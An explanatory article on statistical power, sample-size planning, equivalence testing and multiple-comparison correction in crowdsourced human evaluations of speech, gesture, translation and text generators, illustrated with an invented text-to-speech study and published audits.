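# Statistical power and multiple-comparison correction in crowdsourced human evaluations of generative models

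## How raters' judgments become a claim that one system is better

In crowdsourced human evaluation, developers pay many people online to score or compare the outputs of generative models, the computer systems that produce speech, music, gesture, images or text. They then rank the systems by the results. Developers use human raters because automatic quality scores can be badly wrong. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, compared six commercial speech synthesisers with recordings of human actors. Listeners found the actors the most human-like, but the actors scored below every synthesiser on all three of the study's automatic measures of naturalness.

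Raters disagree, and a different group of raters or a different set of sentences would have produced somewhat different average scores. A developer who reports that one system beats another is therefore making a statistical claim, and its strength depends on the study's statistical power and its correction for multiple comparisons. Power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when that difference exists, so a study with low power is likely to miss real improvements. Correcting for multiple comparisons means requiring stronger evidence from each test when a study runs many, because with enough tests some differences will look convincing by chance.

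### A small study, from sentences to scores

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether her new text-to-speech system, B, sounds more natural than her old one, A. She chooses 40 sentences, the items of the study, and has both systems read each one, which gives 80 clips. She sets the clips to the same loudness because differences in volume affect ratings of naturalness (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*). Both systems use the same voice so that a rater's preference for one speaker isn't mistaken for a difference between the systems.

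Next she needs raters. Many studies find them through Prolific, a platform where researchers can filter paid participants by country, first language or hearing. Older studies often used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but Amazon plans to close it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The platform can affect the scores. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025), Lechler, Moradi and Balic ran the same test of speech codecs (programs that compress speech for transmission) on both platforms and with expert listeners at their company. All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order, but the Prolific scores were closer to the experts' and were stable with about 15 responses per clip, compared with about 25 on Mechanical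 Turk.

Some online raters click through without listening, so researchers mix attention checks in with the real trials. An attention check resembles any other trial until a voice or a caption tells the rater which answer to give. Girard and colleagues put four in each session. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a contest between systems that generate gestures to accompany speech, also used four and removed anyone who failed two or more.

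Another kind of check, the gold question, uses a clip whose quality the researcher already knows. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, built gold questions into a tool for rating speech quality and ran one test five times with new raters each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the five runs was 0.71 among submissions that passed the gold question and 0.06 among those that failed it. This gap is not a clean measure of what the filter adds, because the two groups differed in size and a small group gives noisy averages even when its raters are careful.

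In the invented study, two of the 22 participants fail the checks. The other 20 each rate all 80 clips for naturalness from 1 to 5, which makes 1,600 judgments. System A averages 3.80 and system B averages 3.95.

### Ways to collect a judgment

Those averages are mean opinion scores, or MOS. The rater hears one clip at a time and gives it a number, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The format is very common in speech research, but the scores depend on the context of the test, and Cooper and colleagues warn that MOS from different listening tests cannot be meaningfully compared. Naderi and Cutler found that scores shifted even between runs of the same test. Agreement between their five runs was 0.72 for the raw scores and rose to 0.91 once they subtracted each run's score for the same unprocessed speech. Differences within a test are more stable than the scores themselves, which is a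 good reason to have the same raters score both A and B.

Raters who hear clips in isolation can also miss small differences. MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) puts several versions of the same material on one page, each with its own slider from 0 to 100. One version, the hidden reference, is an unlabelled copy of the original. Another, the anchor, is deliberately degraded to mark the bottom of the scale. Researchers can also use these two versions to screen raters. Lechler and colleagues disqualified people who, on more than a fifth of the questions, scored the anchor above the reference or gave everything except the anchor the same score. The type of degradation matters. When Lechler and colleagues piloted an anchor that only lacked high frequencies, raters found it harder to judge the compression faults in the other clips.

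There is no standard way to make a bad example of gesture, so *HEMVIP* (Jonell, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) kept MUSHRA's parallel sliders for video but made the anchor and the reference optional. It tested the format by repeating an earlier pairwise study of gesture systems, this time with eight videos on a page. Raters took 176 seconds per page on average. Raters in a comparable pairwise study had needed 32 seconds per pair, so comparing all 28 pairs of eight systems would take 896 seconds. The format was faster, but most raters mentioned how repetitive the pages were.

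In a pairwise preference test, the rater plays two outputs and picks one. Girard and colleagues forced a choice, while other researchers allow a tie. Jonell and colleagues note that picking is easier than scoring and usually better at exposing subtle differences. But a choice carries little information, because a rater who slightly prefers B gives the same answer as one who strongly dislikes A. Kucherenko and colleagues moved from three response options to five, ranging from a clear preference for one video through a tie to a clear preference for the other, because the three-option version had given imprecise results the year before. Speech researchers use a seven-point version called comparison MOS, which runs from −3 to +3. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) recommend it for fine-grained comparisons, when ordinary scores may bunch together.

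### Testing the difference

B leads by 0.15 points. To see whether that could be luck, the developer averages the 20 ratings of each clip and, for each sentence, subtracts A's average from B's. The 40 differences have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation, roughly their typical distance from that mean, of 0.50. Dividing 0.50 by the square root of 40 gives the standard error, 0.079, which estimates how much the mean difference would vary from one set of 40 sentences to another.

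The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the true difference between A and B is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. B's lead is 0.15 / 0.079 = 1.9 standard errors, which a t-test, the usual test for a difference between averages, converts into p = 0.065. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so the result does not mean there is a 6.5% chance that the systems are equal. They put equal emphasis on the other assumptions. For example, a developer who tries several analyses and reports the best one can get a small p-value even when there is no real difference.

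Before collecting data, the developer chooses a significance level, nearly always 0.05, and she will call the difference significant if p is no larger than that. B's lead, with p = 0.065, is not significant. The level is also the risk she accepts of a false positive, which is a significant result when A and B are actually equal. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when B really is better. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative, and it depends on the size of the true difference. This design would detect a true advantage for B of 0.25 points about 87% of the time, but an advantage of 0.15 points only about 46% of the time. Sample-size formulas reverse this calculation to find how many judgments a developer needs for the power she wants.

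A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the precision of the measurement, so the developer should also report an effect size, which describes the size alone. Here it is 0.15 points on the five-point scale, or 0.3 when divided by the standard deviation of the differences to remove the units. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.31 and contains every true difference that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level. The 95% describes the procedure, which over many valid studies produces intervals that contain the true difference 95% of the time.

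### Paired, unpaired and rank-based tests

The developer ran a paired test, which compares A and B on the same sentence. Some sentences are hard for any system, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each sentence removes that shared difficulty. An unpaired test treats A's 40 averages and B's 40 averages as two separate groups. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.60, the standard error is √(0.60²/40 + 0.60²/40) = 0.134, and the same lead of 0.15 gives p = 0.27.

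A paired test can only use ratings of two systems that were judged together. The 2023 gesture contest compared 15 sources of motion, but each page had only eight sliders, so a given pair of systems seldom appeared together. Kucherenko and colleagues therefore replaced the paired test of earlier years with an unpaired one, which could use all the ratings of each system.

A t-test also works on averages, which treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Ratings are strictly ordinal, so their order is known but their spacing is not. Cooper and colleagues recommend rank-based tests for them. The unpaired one, the Mann-Whitney U test, in effect compares every A rating with every B rating and counts how often B's is higher. The paired one, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the ranks of those that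 favour B with the ranks of those that favour A. This still depends partly on spacing, because ranking the differences requires judging which gaps are larger.

The choice between a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon test may matter little in practice. Jonell and colleagues applied both to the same 28 contrasts, and the results differed in significance for only one. When they counted only which video scored higher and ignored the size of the difference, they found fewer significant results than with either test.

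### When the difference is not significant

The confidence interval includes both zero and 0.30, an improvement that many developers would be glad to have, so p = 0.065 does not show that A and B sound equally natural. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can arise because no meaningful difference exists or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

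An equivalence test can tell these cases apart. The developer first chooses the smallest difference that would matter to her, say 0.20 points. She then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the null hypothesis that B is better by at least 0.20 and one of the null hypothesis that B is worse by at least 0.20. If she can reject both at the 0.05 level, she may call the systems equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. Hers runs from 0.02 to 0.28, so the study has established neither a difference nor equivalence. With enough data, a developer can establish both when a real difference is too small to matter.

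The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin, the largest difference treated as negligible. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) had 11 people rate how well two language models adjusted the sound of audio clips in response to 30 requests. The small model they had trained scored 0.115 points above OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with p = 0.095. They then ran an equivalence test. The 90% interval for the difference, from 0.002 to 0.229, fits within their margin of 0.25 but would not have fit within 0.20. They defend 0.25 as stricter than a common rule of thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would have allowed 0.44, but this does not establish that listeners would be indifferent to a difference of a quarter of a point.

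The interval may also be too narrow. The statistical model behind it allowed for harsh and lenient raters and for hard and easy requests, but not for some raters or requests favouring one system over the other, which could matter with 11 raters.

### What decides the verdict

The verdict depends not only on the quality of the systems but also on the amount and structure of the data, the number of tests, and what raters were shown and asked. Structure is the easiest to overlook. If the invented developer had analyzed her 1,600 judgments with an unpaired t-test, as if each came from a different person hearing a different sentence, B would have seemed a clear winner. With a standard deviation of 1.0 among the ratings, the standard error would be 0.05 and p about 0.003, whereas the same data gave a p of 0.065 before. Large totals can mislead readers in the same way. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026),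 a benchmark of synthetic speech in several English accents, contains 19,600 sets of ratings from only 25 listeners, who rated 784 samples each. These ratings provide a lot of evidence about the samples but much less about listeners in general.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of systems. The gesture contest had 15 sources of motion, which form 105 pairs. If all 15 had been equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would have produced about five significant differences on average. Corrections reduce the risk of such false positives but also reduce power.

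Kucherenko and colleagues showed raters silent segments of about nine seconds when asking how human-like the motion looked, because the content of speech can sway judgments of gesture. The wording of the question also affects the results. Girard and colleagues gave the same trials to two groups, asking one "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other which agent they would prefer to talk to. The estimated probability that a rater would choose the company Rime's synthesiser over an average system was 68% for the first question and 49% for the second. For Google's synthesiser, it was 33% and 49%. More raters would have made these estimates more precise but would not have made the two rankings agree.

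## How many judgments a small difference needs

The hypothetical developer had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 0.15-point advantage, and could have calculated this before paying anyone. The calculation is simplest for a preference test.

### Preference tests

Let p be the share of judgments that would favour B if the developer could collect them indefinitely. If she collects n judgments, the share she observes varies around p with a standard error of about √(0.25/n). (The exact numerator is p(1 − p), which stays close to 0.25 unless the preference is strong.) If raters had no preference, p would be 0.5. At the 5% significance level, she declares a difference when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5, because a normal curve has 2.5% of its area beyond that distance on each side.

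If the true p sat exactly on that threshold, the observed share would pass it half the time, so power would be 50%. For 80% power, p has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The distance from 0.5 to p must therefore be

p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25/n)

and solving for n gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

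where z_α/2 is the 1.96 that comes from the significance level and z_β is the 0.84 that comes from the power. Their sum, squared, is 7.85. If 60% of judgments truly favour B, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 judgments. For a 55% preference she needs 785, and for 52% about 4,900. Asking for 90% power replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and adds about a third to each figure.

Halving a model's lead over a 50% win rate quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. With ten times as many judgments, a developer can detect a lead about a third as large.

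These figures are minimums. They assume that judgments are independent, but ten answers from the same rater are not. They also assume a single comparison, and correcting for several makes each test stricter. Ties raise the number further. If 30% of judgments are ties and the analysis drops them, detecting a 55% preference among the rest takes about 1,120 judgments instead of 785.

### Average ratings

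For ratings the multiplier of 2.80 stays the same and only the standard error changes. In an unpaired test, where each system has n scores with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n). To find a true difference d with 80% power, each system needs

n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / d²

The developer's clip averages had a standard deviation of 0.60. To detect an advantage of 0.15 points this way, she would need 2 × 7.85 × 0.36 / 0.0225, or about 251 clips from each system.

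In a paired test, n is the number of sentences that both systems read, and σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores:

n = 7.85 × σ_d² / d²

Her differences had a standard deviation of 0.50, which gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0225, or about 88 sentences. A t-test needs one or two more because it has to estimate the standard deviation from the data. Pairing cuts the requirement by almost two thirds. With 20 raters hearing every clip, 88 sentences still require 3,520 judgments, more than twice what she collected. She would need 349 sentences and nearly 14,000 judgments to detect half the difference, 0.075 points.

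### The smallest detectable difference

Often the budget is fixed first, and a developer can then calculate the smallest difference she can detect with it. At 80% power, that difference is 2.80 standard errors. In the invented study, 40 sentences give a standard error of 0.079 points, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.22 points. In a preference test, the smallest detectable preference is 64% with 100 independent judgments and about 54% with 1,000.

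The smallest difference a study could reliably detect is more useful to readers than a statement that the study had enough power, because they can compare it with differences they care about. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of how well people understand explanations of an AI system, reports that its design had 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy with about 50 Prolific participants per condition. That figure applies to one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in a single predicted direction. For the more usual two-tailed test, it would be about 9.7 points.

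Choosing the difference to plan for is the hard part. A common choice is the estimate from a pilot or an earlier paper. Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* that such estimates tend to be too large, because people follow up the results that look interesting. Suppose that 65% of judgments truly favour B, but a pilot happens to find 72%. If the developer plans for 72%, she collects 41 judgments instead of the 87 she needs, and her real power is a little under 50%.

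The other common choice is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Gelman and Carlin object that this can also exceed the true effect and so leave the study too small. The objection matters less when a developer is choosing between systems. If she would switch to B only for a preference of at least 55%, she loses little by missing a 52% one. The objection does matter when she wants to claim that no difference exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of possible differences, which at least makes the assumption visible.

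Card and colleagues also describe a method for designs that no simple formula fits. The researcher writes a short program that generates fake judgments with a known difference between the systems and the variation she expects among raters and items. She runs her planned test on thousands of datasets generated this way, and the proportion in which the test detects the difference is its power.

### What low power does to a significant result

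Low power matters even when a result is significant, as Card and colleagues' opening example shows. In a population where 65% of people prefer system B, a sample of 100 people yields a significant result more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) have to choose B for the result to reach significance, so any significant result in B's favor overstates its lead.

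Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. The table gives both for a preference test with 100 independent judgments, in which a result is significant if at least 61 favour the same system.

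| True preference for B | Power | Average share for B when B wins significantly | Exaggeration of the lead over 50% | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83% | 66% | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 60% | 46% | 64% | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 55% | 14% | 63% | 2.6 times | under 1% |
| 52% | 5% | 63% | about 6 times | 12% |

The third column barely changes. Whether the true preference is 60% or 52%, a significant win for B shows up as 63% or 64%, because observed preferences below 61% don't reach significance in this design. A reader who sees only the published figure cannot tell these cases apart.

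According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, while sign errors become a problem only below about 10%. At 80% power, the expected exaggeration is only 12%. One of their examples is a published claim, based on 2,972 people, that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one point. Even if it were a full point, that sample, though large for most purposes, would be too small to estimate it reliably. A significant result would have had a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way and would have overstated the effect about eightfold.

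*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) argues that these error rates help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, and that researchers should instead test against a minimum effect. In a preference test, that could mean trying to reject the hypothesis that B's share is 52% or less, so that a significant result establishes a lead of at least some minimum size. This requires more judgments. If the true share is 60%, the developer has to establish a gap of 8 points instead of 10, and at the same strictness she needs about 307 judgments instead of 196. Exaggeration ratios are also difficult to use in practice because they depend on a guess about the true effect, and a sceptic can always guess low. The threshold of 61 out of 100 involves no such guess, and a reader who knows it can see that a reported 63% only just passed it.

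### Power calculated from the observed result

A developer with a disappointing result may want to know whether her study was too small. The obvious calculation treats the observed difference as the true one in the power formula. For the invented study, with a lead of 0.15 points and a p-value of 0.065, this gives a power of 46%. She might conclude that B is probably better and that the study lacked the power to prove it.

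The 46% is only the p-value in another form. Once the test and the significance level are fixed, each p-value corresponds to one value of this "observed power". A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to about 50%, 0.01 to about 73% and 0.30 to about 18%. Every non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, so one could blame a small study for any of them, even when the systems are truly equal. For significant results, observed power is likely to be too high because the observed difference is likely to be exaggerated.

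Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed effect for this reason. Gelman and Carlin agree with the criticism but still recommend calculating power after a study if the assumed effect comes from outside it. The standard error can come from the data because it describes the precision of the design, not the size of the effect. The developer can therefore say afterward that her study could reliably detect only differences of 0.22 points or more, but she should not calculate its power from the 0.15 points she observed. Her confidence interval already shows which differences remain plausible.

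### Audits of published evaluations

Card and colleagues searched the papers from the 2019 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, one of the main conferences on language technology. They found 86 papers that used people to compare models, with 97 experiments in total. Only 24% of the experiments included any significance test, although the papers marked the best scores in bold or with a star for 63%. Only one paper reported a power analysis, and it gave few details.

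They then extracted 117 comparisons between a new model and the best existing one from rating-scale experiments in 41 papers. In 69% of these comparisons, raters judged 100 items or fewer. The experiments usually collected three ratings per item, though a third did not report the number.

Card and colleagues used several large public datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary, then simulated experiments with those values to find out what such designs could detect. With the higher level of variation, typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with little variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item. The datasets were a convenience sample, so these figures are a guide to the order of magnitude.

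Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that the situation was worse than Card and colleagues had suggested. Card and colleagues had simulated ratings on a continuous scale and assumed that every rater judges every item. Howcroft and Rieser simulated ordinal ratings, with each rater seeing only 25 items. They compared the usual analysis, which treats the categories as evenly spaced numbers, with one that uses only their order. The order-based analysis needed about 50 items to match the power that the usual one had with 100. In the datasets they examined, nine of twelve estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of a step on the rating scale. Detecting a difference of that size with 100 items and three ratings each would require the order-based analysis, which most researchers did not use, unless variation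 was low.

The twofold gain is probably an upper estimate. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from the same kind of model they recommended for the analysis, which favours that model. They ran only 100 simulated experiments per setting, so each power figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

Real annotations of summaries show the same shortage of power. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers check which facts from human-written summaries of 500 news articles also appeared in summaries by 12 systems. They grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic measure of the share of words in the human-written summary that also appear in the system's summary. For pairs 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and about 0.50 with 500. The 50 to 100 articles that researchers typically used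 gave power of 0.80 only for gaps above 5 points. Because these gaps are in ROUGE and not in human judgment, they can't be used directly in the formulas above. Grouping by ROUGE may also explain why power rose so slowly. A fixed difference with power of 0.20 at 100 articles should reach about 0.70 at 500, but pairs with similar ROUGE gaps can have very different gaps in human judgment.

Companies that collect far more judgments run into the same limit, because their systems are also closer in quality. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems that Microsoft had run over two years, with about 600 judgments per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For each language pair, they looked for the threshold above which 95% of score differences were significant. For English to French it was 3.8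 points, but half of the comparisons showed differences of 1.2 points or less. The median difference was below the threshold in nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, and they concluded that most of the budget was spent on comparisons that ended in ties.

Even this somewhat overstates what the evaluations can detect. Wei and colleagues sorted the comparisons by observed difference, which is significant roughly when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. In similar translation datasets, the standard deviation of a single rating was between 26 and 29 points. With a standard deviation of 27 and 600 ratings per system, an observed difference becomes significant at about 3.1 points, but a true difference must be about 4.4 points for the design to detect it 80% of the time.

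Wei and colleagues estimated that at least twice as many judgments would be needed before half of the past comparisons reliably reached significance, and called their estimates a lower bound. The unpaired formula gives a much higher number. With the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 1.2 points takes about 7,900 ratings per system, thirteen times what Microsoft collected. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. This is slower than the exponential growth Wei and colleagues describe, but it still soon becomes unaffordable.

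### When low power favours the claim

A weak test usually works against a developer who wants to show that her system is better, but it helps one who wants to show that her system is as good as a person. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, partly because raters' scores showed no significant difference between its translations and human ones. A test with little power is likely to produce that result whatever the quality of the system.

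In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) reexamined the data. The original paper had reported at least 1,827 judgments per system, but raters had scored the same translations repeatedly. Each system had only about 181 distinct translations, and just 92 of them were of text originally written in Chinese. The rest were of Chinese text that had itself been translated from English, which tends to be easier to translate back.

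Critics had already asked for raters to judge whole documents, because a sentence that looks fine on its own can look wrong in context. But documents take longer to rate, so studies include fewer of them, and one of the re-evaluations had used 55. Graham and colleagues calculated the power to detect a small difference between two systems, where a translation by one has a 47% chance of scoring below a translation by the other (50% would mean no difference). Power was just above 80% with about 1,500 separately rated segments per system, the usual number in the field's annual competition, but 8% with 55 documents.

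They then ran the comparison both ways with new raters. When raters scored sentences one at a time, in order and with the document in view, the human translations averaged 80.3 out of 100 and the system's averaged 76.5. The difference was significant, with roughly 900 distinct segments for each. When raters scored whole documents, about 110 for each, the averages were 78.9 and 76.0, and the difference was not significant. The gap was slightly smaller for documents, but the loss of significance came mostly from the smaller sample. A researcher who ran only the document version could have claimed in good faith that the system had reached human parity.

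In the sentence ratings, Graham and colleagues found no significant difference between the system and machine translations that people had corrected. They called this tie legitimate because the sample was large enough, but by the stricter standard they had applied to the 55 documents, 900 segments give only about 60% power. Showing that the two are equivalent would require an equivalence test with a stated margin.

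### The case for small samples

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), however, concluded in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that about 50 articles are enough to establish which of two summarisation models people prefer. They had annotators rank three models' summaries of 100 articles from each source, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those 100 and checked whether the winner stayed the same. They reported that it always did with sets of 50.

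A small sample is enough to detect a large difference. On one set of news articles, annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to those of StableLM, an open model, 79% of the time. By the formula, detecting a preference that strong takes 23 judgments. Fifty independent judgments are enough to detect any preference above about 70%.

The same articles also produced a win rate of 54% for StableLM over a third model, FlanT5. Detecting a true preference of 54% takes more than 1,200 judgments. Even if all three annotators' rankings of the 100 articles counted as 300 independent judgments, the confidence interval would run from 48% to 60%. Drawing smaller sets from the same 100 articles cannot show which model is better, because it tests only whether part of the sample agrees with the whole, and the whole sample may have favoured the wrong model by luck. It is also odd that the winner never changed,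 since with a win rate of 54%, a fair number of random sets of 50 should favour FlanT5.

*Testing the Testers* (2025), a comparison of three platforms for testing voice assistants, justifies its sample in a similar way. Ten Prolific participants judged each pair of simulated conversations. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers kept a random five of the ten, so they concluded that more participants would only add cost. This suggests that their ranking did not depend on a few individuals, but it gives little evidence about whether a close result would be the same with new participants and new conversations.

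### Whether practice has improved

The most recent large survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by language models. None of the papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence levels. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were 170 samples and three annotators. Fifteen percent did not give the sample size, and 23% did not give the number of annotators.

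For 2019, Card and colleagues found one power analysis in 97 experiments and significance tests in 24%. The difference between 24% and 9% is not evidence of a decline, because the two surveys covered different kinds of papers and counted different things. Mei and colleagues left out translation, for example, where significance testing has a longer tradition. The median of 170 samples is larger than the 100 or fewer used in most of the 2019 comparisons, but the differences between the surveys limit this comparison too. If each of the 170 samples were one independent preference judgment, the smallest detectable preference would be 61%.

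Studies in which people interact with a system tend to be even smaller. *SPHERE* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate such systems, found that only five of 39 papers used more than 30 participants.

Some guidelines now cover statistical power. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a power analysis or another justification of the sample size, along with the effects that the study could detect. An earlier form for documenting human evaluations includes a question about power. In response, *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which introduces an automatic measure of whether legal sentences keep their meaning, reports a power of 0.33 for the comparison between its two best measures. That is unusually candid, but the answer omits the true difference it assumes, and power can only be calculated for a specified difference.

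A few recent studies do plan their sample sizes in advance. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods meant to help language models reason about what people think and want. The researchers recruited two groups of 50 participants and aimed for 80% power to detect even weak agreement among them about which method was best. They set weak agreement at 0.10 on a scale where 1 means that everyone gives the same ranking. They found no strong and consistent preference. Because they specified this threshold, readers can tell that the result makes agreement well above 0.10 unlikely but doesn't rule out weaker agreement.

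## More raters, more items or more ratings per item

Suppose 100 raters each score the same 20 sentences read by system A and by system B. This gives 2,000 judgments of each system, but many of them partly repeat one another. A rater who dislikes A's voice will probably mark it down on all 20 sentences, and if B mispronounces a name in one sentence, all 100 raters hear the same mistake. An analysis that treats the judgments as independent makes the comparison look far more precise than it is.

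### Three sources of variation

When the same raters judge the same items for both systems, a rater's general strictness cancels in the subtraction, just as the difficulty of a sentence does in a paired test. Other variation remains. Raters differ in taste, so some like A better than most people do, and the variance (the squared standard deviation) of these personal leanings is σ²(rater×system). Each system also does unusually well on some sentences and badly on others, which gives σ²(item×system). The rest is error, such as a rater's inconsistency from one minute to the next. With R raters, I items and N judgments per system, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

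2 × [σ²(rater×system)/R + σ²(item×system)/I + σ²(error)/N]

The formula has a 2 because both systems contribute variation of each kind. It assumes a balanced design, in which every rater and every item contributes equally to both systems. Extra judgments from the same raters on the same items increase N but not R or I.

Take variances of 0.05 for rater×system, 0.10 for item×system and 0.80 for error, on a scale from 1 to 5. Error accounts for most of the variation in any single score, so collecting more scores looks like the obvious remedy. For 100 raters and 20 sentences, however, the formula gives

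2 × [0.05/100 + 0.10/20 + 0.80/2,000] = 2 × [0.0005 + 0.0050 + 0.0004] = 0.0118

The square root, 0.109, is the standard error. Multiplying it by 2.80, the multiplier for 80% power, gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.30 points. The 20 sentences contribute 85% of the total variance, and error contributes the least of the three terms. The table applies the same variances to other designs.

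| Raters | Items | Judgments per system | Ratings per item, per system | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.29 |
| unlimited | 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.28 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.09 |

Doubling the number of raters doubles the bill and improves the result by a hundredth of a point. Spreading the original 2,000 judgments over 100 sentences costs nothing extra in rater time and brings the figure down to 0.17. Only in the last row, where each rater judges a single sentence in both versions, are the 2,000 judgments of each system really independent of one another. (The rows with 20 items are slightly optimistic. A t-test on so few items needs about 2.95 standard errors instead of 2.80.)

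### Why power can stop rising

Psychologists have the same problem when they ask participants to respond to faces or words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give power calculations for a wide range of such designs. They show that if the number of stimuli stays fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. They call this surprising because, in their experience, many researchers assume that enough participants will guarantee adequate power.

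Their example is a difference of half a standard deviation between conditions that use separate stimuli. If differences between stimuli make up 30% of the variance, their formula limits power to roughly 20% with eight stimuli and 70% with 32, even with thousands of participants. In the speech example, a true difference of 0.20 points would reach significance only about half the time with 20 sentences, even with unlimited raters. Studies often have many more participants than stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli.

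They offer rules of thumb for choosing what to add. More raters help most when raters vary more than items in how they respond to the systems, and more items help most when the reverse is true. If the two vary about equally, enlarging the smaller sample is better, since going from 10 items to 20 helps more than going from 300 raters to 310. In the formula, one extra rater reduces the bracketed sum by about σ²(rater×system)/R², and one extra item reduces it by about σ²(item×system)/I². With 100 raters and 20 sentences, one new sentence reduces the sum about as much as 50 new raters would.

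Raters also don't have to judge the same items. Judd and colleagues show that, for a given number of responses per person, giving every participant different stimuli always yields more power. If 30 people give 15 responses each, a shared set contains 15 stimuli and separate sets contain 450. If 450 are too many to prepare, they suggest a compromise, such as three groups of ten people with 15 different stimuli per group, or 45 in total. Finding stimuli is often the hard part in psychology. New sentences for a text-to-speech system cost almost nothing, but in a study that includes human recordings or motion capture, every item costs money.

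Each rater should, however, judge both systems. Suppose rater strictness has a variance of 0.20. If separate panels of 100 people judge A and B, differences in strictness no longer cancel out. In the design with 100 sentences, the smallest detectable difference then rises from 0.17 to 0.25 points, even though the study uses twice as many raters.

### The developer's 20 raters

The developer in the invented study ran a paired test on 40 sentence averages. The test accounted for the random choice of sentences but treated her 20 raters as fixed. Her squared standard error was 0.00625. If the rater×system variance is 0.05, accounting for the choice of raters adds 2 × 0.05/20, or 0.005, to that figure. The standard error then rises from 0.079 to 0.106, the p-value from 0.065 to about 0.16, and the smallest detectable difference from 0.22 to 0.30 points.

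Her plan to detect an advantage of 0.15 points with 88 sentences loses more power. With the same 20 raters, its power is about 40% instead of 80%, and even unlimited sentences would raise it only a little above 50%.

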